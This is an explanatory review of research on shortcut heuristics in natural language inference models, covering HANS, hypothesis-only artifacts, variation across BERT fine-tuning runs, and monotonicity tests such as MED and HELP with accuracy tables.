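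A hypothesis-only model can score highly without exploiting an artifact. In one of the ten datasets, the hypotheses included "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". Anyone who knows what the words mean can label these correctly without a premise. Poliak and colleagues considered this a different kind of bias because it reflects facts about the world, but such pairs still don't test inference from one sentence to another.

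### Did the full models use these clues?

The hypothesis-only results show that the clues exist, but a model that reads both sentences might not depend on them. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "Easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "Hard" pairs, which it got wrong. They tested three strong models of the time on both. ESIM, for example, scored 92.6% on the Easy pairs of SNLI and 71.3% on the Hard ones. On the matched genres of MultiNLI, it scored 86.2% and 59.3%.

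Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". The gaps of 21 and 27 points support this, but the Hard pairs may include more ambiguous sentences and wrong labels, which would lower any model's score. The same figures show that the models did use the premise. A model that relied only on the classifier's clues would have got almost none of the Hard pairs right, because the clues failed on those pairs.

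A model that treats "no" in a hypothesis as a sign of contradiction will tend to reject valid monotonicity inferences, such as the one from "No dogs ran" to "No small dogs ran". It is less clear whether the full models did this, because false contradictions did not increase when Naik and colleagues added a clause containing "not" to their hypotheses.

Deleting the Easy pairs from the training data would not solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if you remove every contradiction containing "no", the word will appear mostly in entailments and neutral pairs, which creates a new artifact. Models can also learn true facts from many Easy pairs, such as that dogs are animals.

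### Three heuristics about sentence structure

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied shortcuts that compare the premise with the hypothesis. They suspected that models use three heuristics, each of which predicts entailment when the hypothesis reuses material from the premise. The last column of the table shows how many MultiNLI training pairs each heuristic labels correctly and how many it labels incorrectly.

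| Heuristic | What it accepts as entailed | Example where it works | Example where it fails | Right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made only of words from the premise | "The lawyer was advised by the actor", so "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer", so "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken string of words from the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer", so "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced", so "The lawyer danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
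| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted", so "The judges shouted" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", so "The actor slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

A complete clause from the premise is also an unbroken string of its words, and any such string contains only words from the premise. The counts for lexical overlap therefore include those for the other two heuristics.

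Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors on the training examples. The lexical overlap heuristic is right for 89% of the pairs to which it applies, and its 261 mistakes add very little to the loss on 392,702 training pairs. In 133 of those mistakes, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right with a second shortcut, which predicts contradiction whenever a negation disappears. It would then be wrong on only the other 128 pairs, about one in 3,000 of the training pairs.

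In its strict form, though, the heuristic applies to only 0.6% of the training pairs, so it cannot be the main source of a high score. A looser version, in which the model treats entailment as more likely the more words the two sentences share, could contribute more. It would also raise scores on SNLI, where Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since the labels are balanced, about 96% of the hypotheses that use only the premise's words are entailments.

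### How HANS tests for them

To test for these heuristics, McCoy and colleagues built a dataset called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One template where a heuristic fails is "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]", with the last three words as the hypothesis. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". A program filled each template 1,000 times, producing 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments.

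The team chose the vocabulary so that a model could not find the answer by judging which sentence was more plausible. A doctor can visit a lawyer as easily as a lawyer can visit a doctor, whereas "The book read the student" is obviously implausible. The team also made sure that verbs such as "believed" each appeared at least 50 times in MultiNLI in every relevant construction. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly learn this from examples in which "believed" was only ever followed by a person.

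McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI: Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads words in sequence; SPINN, which combines words according to a grammatical analysis of the sentence; and the smaller version of BERT. HANS has only two labels, so the team counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" answers as non-entailment. Every model scored at least 93% for each heuristic on the pairs where that heuristic gives the right answer. The table shows the models' 2019 accuracy on MultiNLI and on the HANS pairs where the heuristics fail.

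| Model | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Random guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% on subject-object swaps, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". It also scored 0% when the premise was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". It scored 39% on pairs that split up two nouns joined by "and", and 50% on clauses introduced by words such as "unless".

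The models answered "entailment" to nearly everything in HANS, as the heuristics predict, since every HANS hypothesis uses only words from its premise. But HANS has no low-overlap pairs for comparison, so the scores alone can't show that overlap caused the answer. On MultiNLI, the models scored higher than the 35% or so they would have got by always answering "entailment", so something about the HANS sentences prompted the answer, and overlap is the most likely explanation.

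McCoy and colleagues mainly blamed the training data. Earlier work had shown that BERT could match verbs with their subjects, so it probably had the information needed to tell who mentioned whom, but training on MultiNLI had not taught it that this information affects the label. McCoy and colleagues didn't rule out that the models' design also contributed, since SPINN did better than ESIM on two of the three heuristics after training on the same data.

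### Adding the missing examples

To test whether missing examples were the cause, McCoy and colleagues made another 30,000 pairs from the same thirty templates, none identical to a test pair, and added them to the training set. BERT and ESIM then scored 99% or 100% on every part of HANS, and SPINN scored at least 90%. Decomposable Attention reached only 26% on the overlap pairs where the heuristic fails, because many of those pairs depend on word order.

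MultiNLI scores hardly changed for BERT (84.1% to 84.4%) and ESIM (77.3% to 77.6%). A model could therefore get nearly the same benchmark score whether it failed almost all of the difficult HANS pairs or passed all of them. The other two models lost three to six points on MultiNLI.

The models might have memorised the templates. To check this, the team retrained each model five times, each time holding out six of the thirty templates for testing. BERT's results varied widely. It got 100% of the subject-object swaps right, up from 0%, and 84% of the pairs with adverbs like "probably", up from 8%.

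Other results suggest that BERT had replaced one shortcut with another. In one experiment, training left out sentences like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which does not entail that the senators ran, and sentences like "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors", which entails that the banker ran. BERT scored 100% on the first kind and 3% on the second, so it was answering "not entailed" for almost every pair of either kind. When training included only the valid or only the invalid inferences from passive sentences, BERT scored 0% on the kind left out.

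Across the fifteen templates where the heuristics fail, BERT's average accuracy rose from 12% with ordinary training to 56% when it was trained with added data that left out the template being tested. On the fifteen where the heuristics work, accuracy fell from 98% to 73%. The average across all thirty therefore rose only from 55% to 64%, whereas accuracy was nearly perfect on templates included in the added data.

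Training on HANS-like pairs also helped somewhat with comparative sentences written by other researchers. BERT's accuracy on those where the overlap heuristic fails rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues left open how many added examples a model needs, which inoculation experiments can address.

### What overlap predicts for "no"

HANS contains no monotonicity test, but the overlap heuristic predicts that a model taking one would accept any hypothesis made only of words from the premise. Suppose that the model also rejects any hypothesis that adds a word. This goes beyond the heuristic as McCoy and colleagues define it, which does not apply when the hypothesis contains a new word, but some evidence supports it. The models that Naik and colleagues tested tended to answer "neutral" when added words reduced the overlap, and in SNLI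 an added modifier is itself a sign that the label is neutral.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Label from overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some young people bought tickets | Some people bought tickets | entailment | entailment |
| Some people bought tickets | Some young people bought tickets | non-entailment | non-entailment |
| No young people bought tickets | No people bought tickets | non-entailment | entailment |
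| No people bought tickets | No young people bought tickets | entailment | non-entailment |

The model gets both "some" pairs right and both "no" pairs wrong. A model that could identify the more general phrase but didn't use the direction of the context would give the same answers. In a downward context, the valid inference has the longer hypothesis, and the model rejects it because of the extra word.

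Pairs that replace one word with another can help separate the two explanations. "Some dogs ran" and "Some animals ran" differ by one word whichever comes first, so a model that relies on word overlap gives both orders the same label. It would score 50% on a balanced set of such pairs, in both upward and downward contexts. A model that ignores the direction of the context would still fail only on the downward pairs.

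An upward inference can also make the sentence longer, as in the step from "Some people danced" to "Some people danced or sang". The overlap shortcut wrongly rejects this inference, even though it involves no downward operator. A probe that includes all these kinds of pair can show whether a model has difficulty with downward contexts or with longer hypotheses.

### The same score with different behaviour

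The 2019 HANS results came from one trained copy of each model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) asked whether another copy would behave the same way. They fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

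All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, and on average two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs. But their accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. On swaps involving a phrase such as "behind the manager", it ranged from 4% to 76%.

These differences are too large to be chance effects of the test set. Each type of sentence in HANS has 1,000 pairs, so the standard error of a score is at most about 1.6 points. The small differences on the benchmark may be due to chance. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained image classifiers tens of thousands of times and found that a run that scored well on one half of an ordinary test set did no better than average on the other half. But the differences between runs were real when the test data differed in kind from the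 training data, as HANS does from MultiNLI.

The original HANS scores were low compared with those of the 100 copies. BERT's 0% on subject-object swaps was at the bottom of the range, and its 16% on all the difficult overlap pairs was below the mean of 28%. The best copy scored 55% on those pairs. Every copy got at least 93% of the valid overlap inferences right, so the best copy must have averaged at least 74% over both kinds. Guessing would average 50%, so this copy had learned something about word order.

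Some failures appeared in every copy. No copy scored above 4% on the passives where the heuristic fails, or above 3% on pairs like "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" and "The athletes saw the author".

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of such variation. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that perform equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data, just as many pairs of numbers satisfy the equation *x* + *y* = 10.

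Let *R*(*f*) be the average loss of a model *f* on new examples from the training distribution, and let *F*\* be the set of models the training procedure could return whose *R*(*f*) is close to the lowest possible. The usual held-out test estimates *R*(*f*), so all members of *F*\* score about the same on it. If some follow a valid rule and others follow a shortcut that works equally well on the training distribution, arbitrary details such as the order of the training examples may determine which kind the procedure returns.

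D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a structural failure, where the shortcut improves the benchmark score. In one medical dataset, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought were cancerous. A model trained on those images scores best if it uses the ink, so every run should learn the same shortcut, whereas runs should differ if the problem is underspecification.

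The subject-object swaps fit underspecification well. The passives are harder to classify. All 100 copies failed on them, as one would expect from a structural failure, but BERT scored slightly better on MultiNLI after training on HANS-like pairs that included passives, so handling them correctly did not lower its benchmark accuracy. It seems that a training procedure can consistently favour a shortcut even when the shortcut scores no higher on the benchmark than a better rule.

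The 100 copies all came from a single pre-trained BERT. D'Amour and colleagues also pre-trained the larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each of the five models on MultiNLI 20 times. The resulting 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the matched genres but varied much more on HANS and on most of the tests by Naik and colleagues. On many of these tests, models from the same pre-training run tended to have similar scores, so some of the variation came from pre-training.

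The team then checked whether models with better benchmark scores also did better on the stress tests. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation with the matched MultiNLI score was 0.07 for HANS, 0.08 for the matched word-overlap test and 0.17 for the matched negation test. The highest values, 0.40 and 0.43, were for the spelling tests. Most pairs of stress tests were also only weakly correlated, so a model that did well on one did not necessarily do well on another.

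These low correlations apply to models whose benchmark scores differ by about one point, where much of the difference may be noise. They show that picking the highest benchmark score among several similar runs is a poor way to find the run that generalises best. Small differences between models on a stress test are also unreliable if they rest on one run per model. The correlations don't show that benchmark progress is useless in general. BERT, for example, beat the models of 2018 both on MultiNLI and on most of the stress tests.

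D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern outside NLI. They fine-tuned several BERT models to rate how similar two sentences are, then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They repeated this for many professions and correlated the results with the share of women in each. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, although all of them were about equally good at the rating task.

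### What separates the runs

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggested that the loss has many local minima, sets of weights from which any small change raises the loss. If several are about equally low, chance can decide where training ends. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found evidence for this by blending pairs of fine-tuned models. The blend of two models with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ is (1 − *α*)*w*₁ + *αw*₂, where *α* goes from 0 to 1. The loss stayed low all the way for some pairs but rose sharply in between for others, which means that the two models in those pairs lay in separate low-loss basins.

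The MultiNLI models fell into distinct clusters, with low loss along the path between models in the same cluster. On specially designed tests, models in one cluster behaved as if they ignored word order, while those in another used heuristics based on syntax. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) reports that splitting the 100 BERTs by cluster gives essentially the same two groups as splitting them by score on the HANS overlap pairs.

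To find where in the network the best and worst copies differ, Brown and colleagues took the ten with the highest scores on the overlap pairs and the ten with the lowest, and joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. Joining two copies from the same group hardly affected accuracy on MultiNLI. Joining copies from different groups did no harm if the join was early in the network, but accuracy fell significantly if it was more than about three quarters of the way through the layers. They also compared the copies' internal states statistically, and again found the difference in the later layers.

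All the copies appear to process sentences in much the same way at first and differ mainly in how the last layers use the result. This fits the view of McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen that BERT had information about sentence structure but had not learned to apply it to inference. Brown and colleagues call the better group "generalizing", but this overstates its success. Even the best copy got only 55% of the difficult overlap pairs right, and Juneja and colleagues describe the more successful cluster's strategy as a set of heuristics too.

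## Do models know that "no" and "few" reverse an inference?

A model that relies on word overlap should fail in downward contexts, but testing this requires many sentence pairs whose labels depend on the direction of the context. Early test sets had very few. Yanaka and colleagues count 37 problems that test monotonicity among the 346 in FraCaS, an inference test set that linguists compiled by hand in the 1990s.

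### Early signs from small tests

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) is a benchmark that averages a model's scores on nine language tasks, including MultiNLI. It also has a separate diagnostic set of 1,100 examples, each tagged with the phenomena it tests. Every pair of sentences appears in both orders. For example, "The timing of the meeting has not been set" doesn't entail "The timing of the meeting has not been considered", but the second sentence does entail the first, because nobody can set a time without considering it.

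Wang and colleagues scored the diagnostic set with a correlation coefficient, multiplied here by 100. A model gets 100 if all its labels are right, about 0 if it guesses, and a negative score if it tends to swap the labels. In 2018, none of the 17 baseline models scored above 12 on the downward pairs, and seven scored below zero. Wang and colleagues also found that models with attention, which compares words across the two sentences, treated a deleted word or a more general word as a sign of entailment, even in downward contexts.

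The pattern was stronger in BERT. In *HELP*, a paper mainly about extra training data, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) tested three models trained on MultiNLI. BERT had the highest accuracy on MultiNLI's matched genres, 84.6%. On the diagnostic set, it scored 50.4 on the 30 upward pairs and −67.5 on the 30 downward ones. ESIM, which had 71.3% accuracy on MultiNLI, scored 14.9 and −14.0 on the same pairs. BERT was therefore more often wrong about downward contexts despite its higher benchmark accuracy. Thirty pairs are too few, though, to show which operators or replacements caused the errors.

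### Building a larger test

The Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), which Yanaka and colleagues published in 2019, has 5,382 pairs. Most were built from sentences in the Parallel Meaning Bank, a collection of texts with detailed grammatical annotation. A parser identified how the words of each sentence combine, including which noun phrase belongs to "every" and which part of the sentence "not" applies to. A second program used this structure to mark each phrase as upward or downward. The team then selected sentences containing determiners and downward operators.

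Crowdworkers saw each sentence with one phrase underlined and rewrote that phrase in three more specific ways. They didn't need to know anything about monotonicity, because the phrase's marked direction determined the label. The new sentence was entailed if the phrase was downward and not entailed if it was upward. This produced 15,339 pairs, and the team kept only those whose calculated label all three checkers accepted.

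At this stage, every downward pair was an entailment and every upward pair a non-entailment. The team balanced the labels by swapping the premise and hypothesis of some pairs, which was meant to reverse the label. This doesn't work for synonyms, such as "child" and "kid", because "Tom is no longer a child" and "Tom is no longer a kid" entail each other. It also fails when a worker adds something outside the phrase, as in "The moon has no atmosphere, and the gravity force is too low".

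The finished crowdsourced part has 4,068 pairs. The other 1,314 come from specialists: 1,184 from eleven linguistics publications, 93 from the GLUE diagnostic set and 37 from FraCaS.

| Direction | Entailment | Non-entailment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 628 | 1,192 | 1,820 |
| Downward | 2,072 | 1,198 | 3,270 |
| Non-monotone | 15 | 277 | 292 |
| All | 2,715 | 2,667 | 5,382 |

The labels are nearly balanced overall but not within each direction. A model that always answered "non-entailment" would score 65.5% on the upward pairs, and one that always answered "entailment" would score about 63% on the downward pairs.

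### Some items worked by the rule

The table applies the earlier rule to four MED items. Here *s* is the polarity of the position, and *r* is +1 if the replacement is more general and −1 if it is more specific. The last column gives the answers of a model that accepts a hypothesis only if it is shorter than the premise.

| Premise | Hypothesis | *s* | *r* | Correct label | Label from length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
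| Every cook who is not a tall man ran | The same sentence without "tall" | +1 | +1 | entailment | entailment |
| Tom hardly ever listens to music | Tom hardly ever listens to rock 'n' roll | −1 | −1 | entailment | non-entailment |
| You don't like love stories and sad endings | You don't like love stories | −1 | +1 | non-entailment | entailment |
| Every man sang | Every man sang or danced | +1 | +1 | entailment | non-entailment |

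In the first item, "tall man" is inside the first argument of "every", which contributes −1, and "not" contributes another −1. The two signs cancel, so the position is upward and "man" may replace "tall man". The inference is valid because every cook who is not a man is also not a tall man. If every cook who is not a tall man ran, then every cook who is not a man ran too.

In the third item, "don't" makes the position downward. Dropping "and sad endings" broadens the phrase to include love stories that end well. The inference fails because someone who dislikes the combination may still enjoy those stories.

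Judging by length gives the right answer for the first item, but only because two reversals cancel. MED has 240 upward pairs with this kind of double reversal, and BERT trained on MultiNLI got 74.2% of them right. A model that ignored both operators would also do well on these pairs, so the score isn't evidence that BERT had worked out the two reversals.

### High upward scores, low downward scores

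Yanaka and colleagues tested five kinds of model in 2019. One of them, BiMPM, matches words across the two sentences, as ESIM does. None of the models in the table had special training on monotonicity. The column that adds the upward and downward scores is not from the paper.

| Model | Trained on | Upward | Downward | Sum | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | – | 65.5 | 63.3 | – | 50.4 |
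| BERT | SNLI | 50.1 | 46.8 | 96.9 | 45.8 |
| BiMPM | SNLI | 53.5 | 57.6 | 111.1 | 54.6 |
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI | 66.1 | 42.1 | 108.2 | 51.4 |
| ESIM | SNLI | 71.1 | 45.2 | 116.3 | 53.8 |
| KIM | SNLI | 78.8 | 30.3 | 109.1 | 48.0 |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 82.7 | 22.8 | 105.5 | 44.7 |

Every model did worse on the downward pairs than a baseline that always guesses the most common label for those pairs. BiMPM did slightly better on downward inferences than on upward ones, although Yanaka and colleagues write that all the models were better on upward ones. BERT trained on MultiNLI had the best upward score but the worst overall score, which was below 50% partly because MED has many more downward pairs than upward ones. If both directions counted equally, it would have averaged about 53%.

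Even a model that always answered "non-entailment" would have scored 37% on the downward pairs, so a preference for one label can't explain BERT's 22.8%. BERT must have tended to swap the labels.

The models that were better on upward pairs tended to be worse on downward ones. This is what we should expect if they ignored the direction of the context. Suppose that a model accepts a proportion *g* of the more general hypotheses and a proportion *h* of the more specific ones, whatever the context. In an upward context, the more general hypotheses are the entailed ones, and they make up 34.5% of the pairs. In a downward context, the more specific hypotheses are entailed, and they make up 63.4%. Leaving synonyms aside, the model's accuracy is:

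- upward: 0.345*g* + 0.655(1 − *h*)
- downward: 0.634*h* + 0.366(1 − *g*)

The two scores add up to 1.021 − 0.021(*g* + *h*), which is always between 98% and 102%. Such a model can raise one score only by lowering the other. The extreme case is the model described earlier, which gets every upward pair right and every downward pair wrong.

The sums in the table range from 97% to 116%, whereas a model that followed the rule perfectly would reach 200%. The calculation assumes that the upward and downward pairs are otherwise alike, which is only roughly true, so a sum a few points above 100% is little evidence that a model is sensitive to direction. ESIM's 116% may reflect some sensitivity, but it is still much closer to the 100% expected from a model that ignores direction than to 200%.

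KIM adds information from WordNet to ESIM. It scored about eight points higher than ESIM on upward pairs and 15 points lower on downward ones. Better information about which words are more general seems to have made KIM apply the upward rule more consistently, including to downward pairs, where that rule is wrong.

A larger model did little better. In *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models*, Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) tested the large version of RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI. It scored 94.1% on the matched genres of MultiNLI, but 82.1% on MED's upward pairs and 25.8% on its downward ones. They conclude that such models tend to treat every context as upward.

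The sentences contain enough information for a program to do much better. Chen, Gao and Moss (2021) built NeuralLog, which marks each phrase as upward or downward and then searches for a series of valid replacements leading from the premise to the hypothesis. It scored 91.4% on the upward pairs and 93.9% on the downward ones. The comparison somewhat favours NeuralLog because it uses the same kind of calculus that produced most of MED's labels. But its results show that the low scores don't come from pairs that are impossible to label.

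### Shorter or more general?

High scores on upward inferences and low scores on downward ones could come from a preference for more general hypotheses or from the overlap shortcut, which favours shorter ones. These explanations make opposite predictions about "or", because removing an alternative makes a phrase shorter but more specific. For example, "Not many campers have had a sunburn or caught a cold" entails "Not many campers have caught a cold".

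Yanaka and colleagues score several kinds of pair separately. These are the results for BERT trained on MultiNLI, with the number of pairs in brackets.

| Kind of pair | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|
| Involves "and" | 94.3 (175) | 24.5 (106) |
| Involves "or" | 4.2 (96) | 80.4 (138) |
| Requires knowledge of word meanings | 81.0 (743) | 46.1 (477) |
| Does not require it | 84.1 (1,077) | 18.8 (2,793) |

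The scores for "or" are the reverse of those for "and". BERT got only four of the 96 upward "or" pairs right, such as "Every man sang" and "Every man sang or danced". A model that accepted more general hypotheses would have done well on them. BERT did well on the downward pairs, where the valid inference makes the sentence shorter. On these pairs, it behaved as if the longer sentence entailed the shorter one, as the overlap shortcut predicts.

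Length can't be the whole explanation, because overlap alone would give about 50% on a balanced set of single-word replacements. On pairs that require knowledge of word meanings, BERT scored close to this in downward contexts (46.1%) but much higher in upward contexts (81.0%). BERT had probably learned something about which words are more general, but applied it mainly as if the context were upward. This interpretation is less certain than the result for "or", because the paper doesn't give the mix of labels within each kind of pair.

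Words such as "any" and "ever", called negative polarity items, occur mostly within the scope of a downward operator, so they are a clue to the direction of a context. BERT scored 44.0% on the 266 downward pairs with such a word in the hypothesis, compared with 22.8% on all the downward pairs.

BERT also did poorly in downward contexts on sentences that crowdworkers had not rewritten. On the pairs from linguistics publications and the two older test sets, it scored 74.5% in upward contexts and 33.8% in downward ones. The gap was wider on the crowdsourced pairs, where it scored 87.1% and 21.2%.

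### "Few" and "a few"

There were 394 MED pairs that every model got wrong, and 148 of them were downward inferences with "few". One has the premise "Few of the books had typical or marginal readers" and the hypothesis "Few of the books had some typical readers". If hardly any of the books had readers of either type, then hardly any had typical ones, so the label is entailment.

Adding "a" to "few" changes the answer. If a few of the books had typical or marginal readers, all those readers may have been marginal, so it doesn't follow that a few of the books had typical readers. "Few" creates a downward context in the rest of the sentence, while "a few" creates an upward one.

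Yanaka and colleagues made two new versions of these pairs, one with "a few" in place of "few" and one without "few". Both changes turn a downward inference into an upward one, so they should reverse the label. BERT's predictions stayed the same, and because they had all been wrong for the original pairs, they were now all right by the calculus. On a test containing only the "a few" versions, BERT would have appeared to understand these sentences perfectly.

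This experiment provides more direct evidence than the overall scores because each new version differs from the original only in the operator. Yanaka and colleagues concluded that BERT doesn't understand the difference between "few" and "a few". However, every model had failed on the 148 pairs, so they are not a random sample. BERT might have distinguished the two expressions in easier sentences.

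### Why the benchmark could not reveal the problem

Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences among the 392,702 pairs in the MultiNLI training set. One has the premise "No racin' on the Range" and the hypothesis "No horse racing is allowed on the Range". About 1,700 training pairs have "no" or "never" in both sentences, but most are not downward inferences.

If downward inferences are equally rare in the test data, a set of 10,000 pairs contains about two. A model that got both wrong would lose 0.02 percentage points. Even if the team overlooked nine out of ten such pairs when counting, the loss would be 0.2 points, too small to notice in an accuracy score. The rarity also fits the missing-data explanation, and adding many downward examples to the training data raised BERT's downward score on MED considerably.

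An average over several benchmarks hid the problem too. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that by July 2019 the best GLUE score was 88.4, above the estimate of 87.1 for people without special training. On the diagnostic set, which does not count towards that score, the best correlation was 42, compared with 80 for people. The paper describes downward monotonicity as one of the categories that were "adversarial" for the models.

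Yanaka and colleagues suggest that downward inferences are rare in ordinary text because people seldom have a reason to make them. Their example is actually an upward inference, from "I saw a dog" to "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes". It is valid because adding an alternative broadens the phrase, but nobody would draw it unless the cat already mattered to the conversation. The point still applies to valid downward inferences, which also tend to add detail. Someone who knows that no dogs ran will rarely go on to say that no small dogs with green eyes ran.

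Crowdworkers often wrote true sentences by making a detail more general, which probably also contributed. When the MED team asked workers to make a phrase more specific instead, the workers wrote over two thousand downward inferences that all three checkers accepted.

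## Does more training data repair the failures?

If missing data explains the failures, training on more examples should repair them. A model that improves after training on a few examples from a stress test probably lacked relevant data, while one that keeps failing may be unable to learn the skill.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this idea into a method. They took a model trained on a benchmark, continued its training on a small sample of up to 1,000 examples from a stress test, and scored it on new examples from both. They stopped training once the model's score on the benchmark's development set had not improved for five passes through the sample.

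They applied the method to ESIM and Decomposable Attention, both trained on MultiNLI, using five of Naik and colleagues' stress tests. The method has three main possible outcomes.

| Stress-test score | Benchmark score | Suggested cause of the original failure | Tests with this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the benchmark score | Stays the same | The benchmark's training data lacked such examples | Word overlap, negation |
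| Stays low | Stays the same | This kind of model cannot adapt to the test | Spelling, length |
| Rises or stays low | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for example in their artifacts | Numbers |

On the word-overlap and negation tests, ESIM needed only 100 examples to close over 90% of the gap between its stress-test and benchmark scores. That is less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training set size. But a model can pass each test by learning to ignore the fixed tautology that the test adds, as Naik and colleagues' retrained BiLSTM apparently did on the negation test.

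Neither model closed much of the gap on the spelling and length tests. ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on the length test, so it had little to regain there. A version of ESIM that also took the letters of each word as input did no better on the spelling test, so the weakness was not just in how ESIM represented words.

BERT's later results partly support this division. A gap in MultiNLI should also harm newer models trained on it, while a weakness in an older design need not affect them. BERT lost more than the plain BiLSTM of 2018 on the negation test, but only two points on the length test, where the BiLSTM lost 20. On the spelling test, however, BERT lost slightly more than the BiLSTM.

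The number test gave the strangest result. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples and Decomposable Attention after 750, but both became substantially worse on MultiNLI. It is hard to believe that a network learned to reason about quantities from 100 sentence pairs. Liu and colleagues found that three rules label 82% of the test correctly without looking at a single number:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
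2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of 3,697 pairs.

Naik and colleagues describe the test with the premise and hypothesis swapped in the last two rules. In both versions, the position of the phrase is enough to predict most of the labels. Rules like these would do badly on ordinary sentences, which may be why the models' benchmark scores fell.

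Liu and colleagues left out the antonym test because every pair in it is a contradiction. After fine-tuning, a model could get full marks by always answering "contradiction".

### A training set for monotonicity

In 2019, Yanaka and colleagues generated HELP, a training set of about 36,000 sentence pairs, to test whether missing data explained the monotonicity failures. As with MED, a program took sentences from the Parallel Meaning Bank and worked out the direction of each argument. This time a program also made the replacements, either by substituting a hypernym or hyponym from WordNet or by deleting part of a phrase. It also swapped the two sentences in a pair to produce a second pair.

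HELP has 21,192 downward pairs and 7,784 upward ones. Most of the rest involve "and". The team found 146 unnatural pairs in a sample of 500. In one, the program had turned a sentence about driving experience into the premise "You have no driving happening". The team kept such pairs in the training set.

Adding HELP to MultiNLI raised BERT's correlation on the downward pairs of the GLUE diagnostic set from −67.5 to 29.8. Its upward score rose from 50.4 to 67.0, and its accuracy on MultiNLI's matched genres barely changed (84.6% to 84.4%). The content of the data mattered more than the amount. A set of about 500,000 generated pairs with several quantifiers, but no hypernyms or hyponyms, raised the downward score only to −49.3 and lowered BERT's MultiNLI score by six points.

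The larger MED test gave a similar result. BERT's accuracy on downward pairs rose from 22.8% to 70.3%, while its accuracy on upward pairs fell from 82.7% to 76.0%. Its overall accuracy rose from 44.7% to 71.6%. A version of BERT that saw only the hypotheses scored 41.1% after the same training, so Yanaka and colleagues ruled out clues in the hypotheses alone as the explanation for the gain.

### Learning, or a change of bias?

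Training on HELP must have made BERT more sensitive to something that distinguishes upward from downward pairs. BERT's scores on the two kinds of pair added up to 105.5% before this training and 146.3% afterwards, whereas the scores of a model that ignores direction always add up to about 100%. If BERT had only switched its preference from more general hypotheses to more specific ones, its upward score would have fallen about as much as its downward score rose.

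The table gives BERT's accuracy on particular kinds of pair in MED, after training on MultiNLI alone and after training on both MultiNLI and HELP.

| Kind of pair | Number | MultiNLI | MultiNLI and HELP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward, two reversals | 240 | 74.2 | 28.7 |
| Upward, with "or" | 96 | 4.2 | 32.3 |
| Downward, with "or" | 138 | 80.4 | 40.6 |
| Downward, with "and" | 106 | 24.5 | 40.6 |
| Downward, with a conditional such as "if" | 120 | 15.8 | 20.0 |
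| Downward, requires knowledge of word meanings | 477 | 46.1 | 64.6 |
| Downward, does not require it | 2,793 | 18.8 | 71.2 |

One pair with two reversals has the premise "None of the sopranos sang with fewer than three of the tenors", and its hypothesis replaces "the tenors" with "the male singers". "None" and "fewer than" each reverse the direction, so the position of "the tenors" is upward and the inference is valid. If every soprano sang with at least three tenors, every soprano sang with at least three male singers.

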